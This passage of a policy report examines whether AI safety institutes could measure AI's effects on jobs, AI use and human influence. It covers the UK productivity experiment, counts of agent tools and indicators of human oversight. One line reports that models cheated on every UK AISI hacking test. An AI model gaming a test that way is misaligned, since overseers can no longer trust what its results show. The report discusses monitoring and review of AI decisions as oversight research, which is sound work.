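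Other parts of the government have done a little more. In April the Department of Labor (2026) agreed with the National Science Foundation to research how AI is changing labor markets. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a page of occupational categories, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Exposure is the extent to which AI could do an occupation's tasks or help with them, so it is a judgment about what might happen to workers rather than a record of what has happened to them.

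### Making employers report job losses

Members of Congress want to give the Labor Department better information. The WARN Act already requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but Beech points out that the notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government. The PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose AI-related layoffs, and would improve data on AI adoption and forecasts of AI's effects on employment, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills. Beech mentions a second bipartisan bill on data collection, the Workforce Transparency Act. Both were still proposals in August 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their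 jobs to the Labor Department.

A reporting law would use a power that no AI safety institute has, but the answers might be unreliable because employers would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. One company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, and another might avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. A count of layoffs would also miss employers that stopped recruiting. A form could ask about jobs left unfilled, but managers would have to say how many people they would have hired without AI, and many wouldn't know.

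### Britain's Future of Work Unit

Britain has tried a mixed arrangement. Around the start of 2026, the science department set up the AI and the Future of Work Unit to work across government, with an independent panel drawn from industry, universities, civil society and trade unions. The unit's research arm is inside UK AISI. UK AISI's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) describes the research arm's first published experiment, which measured how much AI helps people with ordinary work tasks.

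The researchers began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations, which breaks jobs down into activities and sorts them into four groups. From each group, the researchers took the activity found in the most occupations and turned it into an exercise that needed no specialist knowledge. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, and Educate Ventures helped design and check the exercises. The researchers recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online panel. Some, chosen at random, could use a leading model from early 2025, and the rest worked without AI. An AI marking system scored the answers, and people marked a subset as a check. The human and AI markers agreed strongly except on the planning exercise, where agreement was somewhat weaker.

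| Exercise | Quality of the answer | Time taken | Points per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Organizing and planning work | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Explaining information to others | No clear effect | −42% | +102% |
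| All four together | +25% | No clear effect | +61% |

"No clear effect" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, which in a study this small is only weak evidence that there was no effect. If each person did one exercise, the study compared about 62 people with AI to 62 without, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The results suggest that AI saved time overall. Scores were 25% higher with AI and points per minute were 61% higher, which implies that people using AI finished about 22% sooner (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). UK AISI calls the results preliminary.

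The four activities occur in all of Britain's 412 occupational groups, but AI wouldn't necessarily make every occupation 25% more productive. The effect on jobs would also depend on how much companies sell. If AI raised each worker's output by 25%, a company that sold the same amount as before would need 20% fewer workers. If lower prices allowed it to sell 25% more, it would need the same number of workers as before. The experiment included no employers or customers, so its results can't be used to predict which would happen.

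UK AISI did have some economic expertise for this work. *AI and the future of work* (2026), reposted by the Institute for the Future of Work, thanks Rado Shopov, UK AISI's economic adviser. But outside organizations supplied much of the rest, including participants and help with the exercises. UK AISI planned to cover more activities and to test AI agents on the same exercises with hardly any human help, but it had listed no follow-up among its publications by late October.

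### When companies hire fewer beginners

A hypothetical example illustrates what labor statistics can and can't do. An occupation employs 200,000 Americans, and employers normally hire 20,000 beginners a year. AI can now do much of the beginners' work. One year, employers hire only 15,000.

The official unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. If the survey reaches 50,000 employed people out of a workforce of 160 million, about 62 of them will be in this occupation. The number in their first year will fall from about six to about five, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Graduates who give up looking for work will also drop out of the unemployment rate, which counts only people who have looked for a job in the past month.

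Beech's survey of federal data shows what the other main sources could contribute:

| Source | What it could show | When | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll survey of employers | Jobs and average hourly pay in each industry | Monthly | Occupation, age |
| Survey of job openings and turnover | Openings, hires and departures in each industry | Monthly | Occupation |
| Wage records | Each worker's earnings and moves between employers | Quarterly, 4 to 6 months late | Occupation |
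| Occupational wage survey | Jobs and pay in each occupation and industry | Yearly, about 6 months late | Hiring, as distinct from total jobs |
| Online job postings | Advertised jobs, often with skills and pay | Daily | Jobs filled by word of mouth; whether anyone got the job |
| Census Bureau business survey | Whether a company uses AI or plans to | Every two weeks | What it uses AI for, and what happens to its workers |

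An analyst who combined these data might detect a problem within a few months. Job postings would fall first. Wage records would later show that companies in the relevant industries had hired fewer young people, though not for which jobs. A growing number of states collect job titles with their wage records, which would help fill that gap. The analyst would need to treat postings with some caution, since a 2024 analysis found that about a fifth of online listings were for jobs the company never meant to fill.

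None of this would show that AI was the cause. Higher interest rates, moving work abroad or overhiring in earlier years could produce the same figures. The next step is to check whether hiring fell more at companies that use AI. The Census Bureau holds both the survey answers on AI and the wage records, but Beech found that the two aren't linked. Linking them would help a great deal but wouldn't settle the matter, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that affect hiring. For example, they may be growing faster or trying harder to cut costs.

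Researchers usually get around this by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, did this for the investment firm Apollo, covering 321 American occupations. They measured exposure by how people used Anthropic's Claude. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, but no detectable effect on employment. In Britain, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than if pre-ChatGPT hiring patterns had continued.

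Both results could be right, even for one country. In the example, hiring falls by a quarter, but total employment in the occupation falls by only 5,000 out of 200,000, or 2.5%, in the first year. A study of employment could easily miss that decline, even though new graduates would find it much harder to get jobs. Both estimates also depend on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. Interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and if occupations exposed to AI were more sensitive to them than others, higher borrowing costs caused some of the apparent effect of AI.

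### What model testing could add

A testing institute could help by finding out which entry-level tasks AI can do and when it became able to do them. Suppose testers found that models could first do an occupation's routine tasks reliably in March 2026. If hiring of beginners had already dropped in mid-2025, AI probably didn't start the decline, unless employers were acting on what they expected it to do. If hiring dropped after March 2026, and dropped most where beginners had mainly done those routine tasks, AI is a much more likely cause.

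Economists mostly use a cruder method, estimating exposure from written descriptions of tasks, often O*NET's. *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how accurate such estimates are. Beech notes that O*NET's entries rest on an average of 71 observations per occupation and that some of the data date from 2006. Testing current models on current tasks would at least fix the part of the problem that concerns AI.

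British officials already use this sort of evidence. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* includes a chart of the length of software tasks that different models complete half the time. The chart is a good measure of progress but a poor guide to hiring, because few employers would replace a beginner with something that fails half the time. Even a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To help labor economists, an institute would need to report which tasks models can do at a success rate that an employer would accept, and how much checking the models' work needs.

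The institute could publish such a list as a by-product of model testing, without monitoring society, and the labor department could do the rest. But the list alone would be a bad forecast of employment effects. The UK government notes that AI could affect the labor market even if models stopped improving, because companies are still adopting existing ones. Somebody has to measure that adoption, and business surveys are the natural tool.

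### Would labor departments notice in time?

The most common complaint about official labor statistics is that they are slow. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that they can struggle to capture new kinds of jobs created by technology. The delay is a more serious problem when AI is improving quickly. Wage records arrive four to six months late, and in UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, the length of task that models can complete has been doubling in less than five months. An official might therefore be looking at the effects of models that could complete hacking tasks only half as long as current models can. The hub's own delays are another reason for doubt.

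How much a delay matters depends on how fast jobs change, and economists disagree about that. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a set of proposals for the hub, contrasts economists who expect modest effects in the near term with AI developers and other economists who warn of large ones within one to five years. A six-month delay is tolerable if the change takes twenty years, but if it takes two, the government would lose a quarter of its time to respond.

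The best reply is that an institute wouldn't get the figures any sooner, because it would have to request the same records from the same statistical agencies. Improving the agencies' data is a more direct remedy. GovAI's Sam Manning (2025) proposed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish quarterly figures on moves between occupations, not just between industries. Those figures would show, for instance, whether displaced programmers were finding other technical jobs or leaving the field. Adding job titles to every state's wage records would help even more with the hiring example.

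The hub's private partners could provide faster data, such as a job site's count of this week's vacancies. But the companies choose what to share, and one that cut jobs after adopting AI has less reason to share its records than one that didn't. Data collected this way could make AI look less harmful to workers than it is. Several partners also sell AI, which gives them an interest in that result. The department should use the partners' data for early warning and check it against the wage records once those arrive, so it also needs to keep investing in the slower official figures.

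Labor departments are also exposed to political pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures had been rigged. A labor department that found AI was destroying jobs would be contradicting the White House, which wrote in its AI plan that the technology would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Legal powers to collect data don't remove that pressure, but a center created by the commerce secretary's decision would be even easier to silence.

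### Effects that no department owns

The harder problem is that employment effects spread. If the fall in hiring lasts ten years, universities will lose students from the field, which concerns education officials. Graduates will default on loans and pay less tax, which concerns the finance ministry. Eventually too few experienced people will remain to check AI's work in hospitals or courts, which concerns the health and justice departments. The labor department will have recorded the fall in hiring well, but it has no particular duty to follow the later effects, and each of the other departments may see only a small change in its own figures.

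A government can give one body the job of combining the evidence. The US hub is supposed to do that for three statistical agencies, but all three deal mainly with the economy. Britain's unit had a wider brief to work across government, but it lost its parent department in the July reorganization, about six months after it started. Coordinating units like these depend on ministers' continued interest. UK AISI has no say over training, taxes or benefits, and it would need other departments' records for nearly every question about jobs, though it might look like a safer home for the work now that it is in the Cabinet Office.

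The argument for leaving employment effects to labor departments is strong, and most objections to it are reasons to improve those departments. The argument weakens as effects get further from jobs and pay. For example, statistical agencies already publish labor's share of national income, but payroll records won't show whether an official with the same job and salary can no longer do the work without AI.

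## Whether skill in testing models carries over to measuring AI use

An AI safety institute may not be able to track the effects of AI that labor departments can't. To measure use, its testers would have to find out what millions of people do with AI outside of tests. Some of their skills would help, but the institute would have to hire or borrow people with the other skills it needs.

### Which skills carry over

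The most useful habit testers would bring is distrust of their own measures. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, so completing a task didn't always prove that a model had the skill. Someone who counts software downloads similarly has to ask whether a download means that anybody used the software.

| Task | In a model test | In a measure of AI use | Does the skill carry over? |
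| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing an experiment | Change the model or prompt and repeat the run | Randomly assign people or companies, and follow them for weeks | Mostly, as the persuasion experiments showed |
| Checking the measure | Read transcripts; compare automatic scores with human ones | Check what a download or a survey answer really means | Yes |
| Knowing what models can do | Choose tasks near the limit of a model's ability | Decide which new uses to look for | Yes |
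| Choosing what to count | Pick tasks because they are hard or dangerous | Draw a sample that represents everyone, including people who avoid AI | No; needs a survey statistician |
| Choosing a baseline | Compare with an older model or a human expert | Estimate what would have happened without AI | Only in experiments; otherwise needs an economist |
| Comparing results over years | Replace a test when models find it too easy | Keep the same question, or run the old and new ones together for a while | Partly |

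The last row lists nearly opposite habits for testers and statisticians. Testers have little use for a test once every model passes it, but statisticians still find it worth asking a survey question that everyone answers the same way, because the answers may change. Testers do know how a change of method can distort a trend. For example, UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

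An institute can get some of the skills it lacks from outside. UK AISI's survey on AI companionship used a sample matched to the census, and outside organizations helped with its productivity pilot. It's harder to get a good measure from outside when nobody has measured the subject before, as with the use of AI agents.

### Counting 177,000 agent tools

UK AISI's most ambitious attempt to measure AI use came out in March 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted the tools that developers publish for AI agents. A tool is a function that lets an agent do something outside the model, such as read a database, send an email or click a mouse. Developers usually connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. They package one or more in a small program called an MCP server.

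Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Two public software registries had monthly download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labeled each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analyzing it) or action (changing something), using a taxonomy by the US center. The model also matched each tool to a work task in the O*NET catalog, and classified each server by whether it gave agents access to a narrow setting, such as one company's service, or an open one, such as the whole web.

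Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labeled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time when classifying samples as perception, reasoning or action, and 78% of the time on a server's field of work. The second figure is less impressive because 68% of servers belong to information technology, so two people who assigned fields at random in the right proportions would agree about half the time. Stein focuses on the broadest categories because O*NET's tasks are extremely specific while many tools have broad uses, which makes finer labels less reliable. He suggests having O*NET experts help check more precise matches in future.

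Software and other IT tools made up 67% of the tools and about 90% of downloads. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

That increase is hard to interpret because Stein counts one download of a server as one use of every tool in it. Suppose 100 people download a server with a single reading tool, and another 100 download a server with one reading tool and nine that change files. The method would count 1,100 uses, 82% of them actions, even if nobody changed a file. For servers created before October 2025, Stein also used the list of tools as it stood that month. A server that began with only reading tools and later added action tools would therefore count as an action server from the start, which would make the early share of actions too high and the increase too small.

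**High-stakes uses.** Stein estimated the stakes using an O*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belonged to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems management. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than the stakes of its occupations would predict. But a tool's stakes can differ from those of its occupation. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorize prescriptions.

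The number of servers that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, and an agent may be unable to reverse such a payment. The number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it doesn't suggest that the number of payment servers grew unusually fast.

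Small labeling errors can also distort a count of something rare. If the model mislabeled 2% of the servers that can't make payments, about 360 of the 1,578 labeled as able to pay would be mistakes. Testers could estimate that error by checking a few hundred of the 1,578, which is close to what they already do with automatic scoring.

Public listings of AI tools and their download counts don't show whether anyone ran a tool, who ran it or what they wanted. They also leave out tools that companies build for themselves and the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT. The listing for a browser tool would be the same whether an agent used it to look up a train or to file a tax return.

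The choice of source makes an enormous difference to the results. Stein compares the share of activity that falls under computer and mathematical occupations in several sets of data:

| Source | What it counts | Computer and mathematical share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | 92% |
| OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models | Text processed | 58% |
| Anthropic's service for developers | Usage | 52% |
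| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Conversations | 36% |
| Comet, Perplexity's AI browser | Requests to its agent | 30% |

The units and dates differ, but no reasonable adjustment would turn 92% into 30%. The sources cover different people, because programmers install MCP servers while anyone can use a browser. The Comet figure comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), which draws on hundreds of millions of anonymized interactions. Yang, Yonack and colleagues could use these records because most of them worked at Perplexity. UK AISI would need a company's consent to get such records, which would cover only that company's customers.

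Stein acknowledges most of these limits and recommends using public listings for early scanning, followed by surveys, interviews and company data. The listings do seem to show developments early. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. But this is a single example chosen in hindsight, and plenty of tools on GitHub presumably never lead to a mainstream product.

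The series may not last, either. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that AI had helped to write them, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start making their own tools as needed. The institute could track published "skills" instead, meaning written instructions for combining tools. To keep the trend comparable, it would need to run both counts at the same time before the old one fails.

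It would also need to explain revisions, as statistical offices do. The action share starts at 27% in the paper but at 24% in *How are AI Agents used?*, UK AISI's summary. The US share of downloads is about half in one part of the paper and 57% in another. These differences don't change the main findings, but they would cause trouble in a series that banks or ministers relied on.

The study makes good use of testers' skills. Testers know that tools determine what an agent can do, so Stein knew to look there, and checking the labels against human judgment is ordinary work for a testing institute. The study's weak point is its sample. UK AISI's partner on the project, the Bank of England, could help fill gaps in the sample because it can ask the companies it regulates how they use agents.

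### Did the US center measure adoption of DeepSeek?

Skill in testing models carries over to measuring AI use, but testers mostly rely on other organizations' counts. In 2025, the US center, then called CAISI, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, though they were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

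TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the main adoption figures. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than an American open-weight model had in its first month. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.)

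DeepSeek presumably trailed American models as a whole in adoption but was 25% ahead of this one on this service, since it could hardly be both behind and ahead in the same comparison. The 1,000% figure depends just as much on its starting point, because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025.

The center handled the baseline better when it assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It compared models at the same age, so older models gained no advantage from having been available for longer. NIST reported that a month after release, people had downloaded Kimi from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

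A download count still doesn't measure how many people use a model. A company might download Kimi once and serve a million customers with it, while a student might download gpt-oss five times and then give up on it. One version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop, but few individuals own a computer that could run Kimi, which has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so part of the gap in downloads may reflect the hardware people own.

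These assessments show that a center devoted to testing can add adoption figures to a report with little extra work. The center was comparing Chinese and American models, so it did not need to find out what people did with them. A study of dependence on AI would have to start by finding out what people do with it.

### What became of ARIA

The US government's closest attempt to observe people using AI was Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST program separate from the center. NIST launched it in 2024, partly to support the US AI Safety Institute's testing. The plan combined model testing to check what an application could do, red-teaming in which people would try to make it misbehave, and field testing in which people would use it normally.

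NIST evidently thought its ARIA program needed more than computer scientists. The *ARIA Program Overview* lists a team with backgrounds in linguistics, psychology and psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and attitudes. NIST planned a pilot for late 2024 and a first full evaluation for spring 2025.

Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Testers used them in three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious risks:

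- In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. This represented the protection of private or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's diet and preferences, as a stand-in for problems such as bias when AI personalizes its answers.
- Pathfinder was a travel planner. It represented the risk that a model will confidently state something false.

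Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the riskiest. The full report, NIST (2025), gives three examples, including a meal planner that scored 6.30 in model testing but only 2.80 in field testing. Another example, a TV application, scored higher in field testing (4.29) than in model testing (2.29).

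The pilot is only weak evidence that model tests can't predict what users experience. The meal planner's model test was a short script that included a request few ordinary users would make, for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better". The field tests had only 19 testers, and the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, according to *Branching Out* (2025), which describes the scoring method. The pilot showed that NIST could run all three kinds of test together, but with so few people it revealed little about the applications.

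It didn't measure lasting effects either. The questionnaire asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked what they ate.

The full evaluation planned for spring 2025 doesn't appear to have taken place. NIST was losing staff by then. In February it was preparing to cut 497 people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The following month Axios (2025) reported 73 dismissals, none of them technical staff. But departures continued, and NIST had lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

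These figures don't show how many people ARIA lost or whether the losses caused the delay. It did lose its leader, Reva Schwartz, who was working outside NIST by May 2025. Eight of the 12 people on the original team list co-wrote the pilot report, published that November, but Schwartz and the psychometrics specialist did not.

ARIA has survived mainly as a method. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, and five of its authors were on the original team. Other organizations may find the manual useful, but two years after the pilot began, NIST appears to have published no larger study of people using AI. The episode shows more about continuity than about skill. A measure of social change is of little use until someone repeats it, and NIST assembled a suitable mix of people but lost some of them before they could repeat the work at a useful size.

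### The argument of *Reality Check*

After leaving NIST, Schwartz made a broader case for this kind of work in *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which argues that current evaluation provides little information about AI's real-world effects. The paper distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using AI. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure first-order effects but can't show how people interpret an answer, whether they act on it or how their habits change.

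Schwartz and colleagues want field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use AI over days or weeks while researchers randomly vary the system. They would run these tests through new hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society. They think evaluators neglect such work partly because it is slower and more expensive than benchmarking.

No evaluator seems to have published a direct rebuttal, and some agree with much of the argument. Mark Przybocki heads a NIST division and helped write the ARIA manual. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, he said that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance, and that human testers can reveal effects nobody anticipated.

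An evaluator could fairly answer that many tests are meant to find dangerous abilities early. If a model can break into a company's network, the government needs to know before anyone uses it for that, and a field test would come too late. *Reality Check* is also a position paper and offers no data on how often benchmark results fail to predict what happens later. The eight-week experiment, in which a covertly persuasive chatbot moved opinion far less than one open argument did, is better evidence that a strong effect in a test can shrink in ordinary use.

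Schwartz and colleagues concede that even results from thousands of people "do not automatically ladder up to societal insights" about democracy or the workforce. Field testing would show much of what model tests miss about individual users, but measuring effects on a whole country would still require sampling and a baseline. An institute could borrow some of that expertise from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, where five of the paper's 20 authors work. The laboratory specializes in establishing how far a measurement can be trusted.

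### A result that would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be an institute publishing a measure of AI use that predicted later official statistics. Suppose UK AISI estimated every quarter for two years how much the use of AI agents had grown in each of ten industries, and published each estimate before a statistical office surveyed companies about the same thing. Researchers could compare these 80 predictions with a crude forecast that growth continues at the rate in the last survey.

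If the two methods were equally accurate and the predictions were independent, the institute would almost never come closer by luck in 60 or more of the 80 cases. But one popular product could raise AI use in every industry at once, so the predictions wouldn't be fully independent and the result would be weaker evidence than it looks. It would still be much better evidence than anything available now.

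Stein's data couldn't support those estimates yet, because a download identifies the kind of tool but not the industry of the person who installed it. Payments would be easier to test first. The Bank of England could ask the companies it regulates how many of them let agents make payments, and ask again a year later. If that number had grown quickly after the rise in payment tools, the public listings would have been a real warning, but if it had hardly changed, they had mostly measured programmers' enthusiasm.

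A successful prediction wouldn't prove that the testers' skill was responsible, because anyone can see GitHub and the download counts. A statistical office should therefore make its own predictions from the same data. If it did just as well, there would be little reason to take testers away from testing. If the institute did better, particularly at spotting new uses before anyone had added them to a survey, the likely reason would be its knowledge of the models.

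## Whether an institute could measure loss of human influence

Human influence has no unit that an institute could count, as UK AISI could count published tools when it measured the use of AI agents. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted measures for tracking its loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests this is partly because humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority and no explicit goals. A company can check whether a system did what the company wanted, but an institute has no written statement of humanity's goals to check against.

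Measurement therefore has to start with something smaller, such as one market or one kind of official decision. Kulveit and colleagues proposed several measures in 2025, and other researchers have since proposed others.

### Candidate indicators

In their RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux start from how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a question if they agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If an AI system takes one seat, only one of the three coalitions is still all human. If two copies of the same model take two seats and always agree, the remaining official's vote never matters, even though a third of the panel is still human. The model is then the only minimal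 coalition, and it settles every appeal. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the end point of the loss of human influence.

AI can also reduce officials' influence without having a vote. If a model cuts 100 job applicants to three, the officials make the final choice but have no say over the other 97. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control.

Other proposals are easier to put into practice. An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests sending human overseers cases they ought to reject and seeing how many they approve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how far AI developers let agents review work, choose experiments and authorize actions in AI research. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests chatbots on six behaviors related to users' control over their own choices.

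The table turns these proposals into measurable quantities. Only the labor share has a long official record, so the frequencies for the others are guesses about what would be practical.

| Indicator | Exact quantity | Who holds the data | How often | What an institute would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Economy:** labor's share of income | Employee pay and benefits ÷ gross domestic income | Statistical agencies | Quarterly | Little, beyond evidence of which paid tasks AI can do |
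| **Economy:** handoff at AI companies | Share of serious problems in agents' work that someone catches; days from the agent's action to the fix | AI developers | Quarterly, if developers agree | Planted faults, to check the companies' figures |
| **Culture:** machine-written media | Share of reading and viewing time spent on material mostly written by AI | Platforms, publishers, audience researchers | Monthly, from a sample | Error rates of AI detectors on the newest models |
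| **Culture:** chatbots' support for users' agency | Score on each of six behaviors | Anyone with access to the model | At each release | Results before release |
| **State:** decisions without human review | Decisions that take effect before an official examines the case ÷ all decisions of that type | Government departments | Monthly, from computer logs | A common definition and spot checks |
| **State:** quality of review | Planted wrong recommendations that officials reject ÷ all those planted | Departments, once they run the test | Twice a year | Realistic errors to plant |
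| **State:** make-up of decisive groups | All-human minimal coalitions ÷ all minimal coalitions | Departments and courts | When the rules change | Tests of whether separate AI systems decide alike |
| **State:** ability to overrule or replace a system | Weeks needed to restore a service without the AI; share of cases staff can handle meanwhile | Departments and their suppliers | Yearly drill | Help with designing the drill |

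The two measures of review should be used together. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a person who quickly endorses a machine's choice may have no real control over it. To have control, that person needs time, information and some incentive to disagree. An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, but every case would count as reviewed.

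Suppose a welfare ministry reports that officials review 60% of its AI system's recommendations. Testers plant 200 wrong recommendations among the cases under review, using invented claimants so that nobody loses money, and the officials reject 90 of them, or 45%. If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed cases, the ministry catches 27% of all errors (0.60 × 0.45). With 200 planted cases, the 45% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to reveal whether officials have become much less careful.

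A commenter on the post proposing such tests pointed out that the tests mostly reveal failures that testers expect. They can miss an official who spots the error but says nothing for fear of being blamed for the delay. Testers would have to follow some cases to the end to see whether the decision changed.

For AI companies, the time between an agent's action and a fix includes the time it takes a monitoring system to flag the action, a person to review it, and the company to remedy it. An average could be badly misleading because it leaves out actions that nobody reviews. If staff read only one flagged transcript in 2,000, as Anthropic's reportedly do, the other 1,999 have no review time, and a short average would describe only the few that somebody read. Counting companies' promises of oversight would be worse, because a company can publish them without anyone checking anything. *Assessing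 Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), for example, uses phrases such as "human approval required" as keywords for its indicator of oversight.

The share of media written by AI is the hardest of these to measure. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the measure without giving a current figure, and the obvious method, running articles through an AI detector, could show the share falling when it is rising. Suppose AI wrote 30% of a sample of articles, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of human articles. The measured share would be 32%. A year later the true share is 45%, but newer models write more naturally and the detector catches only 60% of AI-written articles. The measured share falls to about 30%. An institute could prevent that mistake by testing the detector on each new model's writing, ideally before the model is released.

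### What a falling labor share shows

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) put employee pay and benefits at 49.6% of US gross domestic income (the wages, profits and other income generated by production) in the third quarter of 2026. The article says 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The official annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, shows that 1929 was also below half, so 2026 would be the first year below half since then.

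| Period | Employee pay and benefits, % of gross domestic income |
| --- | --- |
| 1929 | 49.5 |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4 |
| 2001 | 56.5 |
| 2006 | 53.4 |
| 2022 | 51.7 |
| 2025 | 50.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6 |

The share has fallen 8.8 points from its peak. It had already fallen 6.7 points by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. Since then the share has fallen by about half a point a year, which is fast, but it fell slightly faster between 2001 and 2006, when chatbots could not have been the cause.

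Economists have other explanations for the decline in labor's share of income. Gregory Daco of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon told Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom. Part of the decline may come from tax rules. The blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites research that attributes about a third of it to business owners who began to take their earnings as profits rather than wages. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that the fall since the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions, and that it happened within industries rather than through a shift toward industries that employ few people. A fall within industries doesn't rule out AI, because a bank that replaced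 its clerks with AI would also lower labor's share within banking.

A falling share doesn't even mean that workers are worse off. econjared gives a simple approximation, in which every term is a percentage:

change in labor's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If pay rises 4%, prices rise 2% and productivity rises 4.5%, workers can buy 2% more than before, but labor's share falls by 2.5% of its value. That would take it from 50.9% to 49.6%, which is the actual change between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

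AI could also lower labor's share of national income without replacing anyone. US national income is roughly $33 trillion a year. If the AI boom added $400 billion to the profits of chipmakers and left all pay unchanged, labor's share would drop from 50.9% to 50.3%. That may be closer to what is happening now than mass replacement. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing some younger ones.

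To find out how much of the fall comes from replacement, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and didn't adopt AI. Suppose labor's share fell from 60% to 55% at the adopters and from 60% to 58% at the others. The three-point difference would be a first estimate of AI's effect. If the adopters produced a quarter of national income, that effect would account for about 0.75 points of the national decline. Researchers would also have to check that the gap didn't open before the companies adopted AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI started falling before ChatGPT's release.

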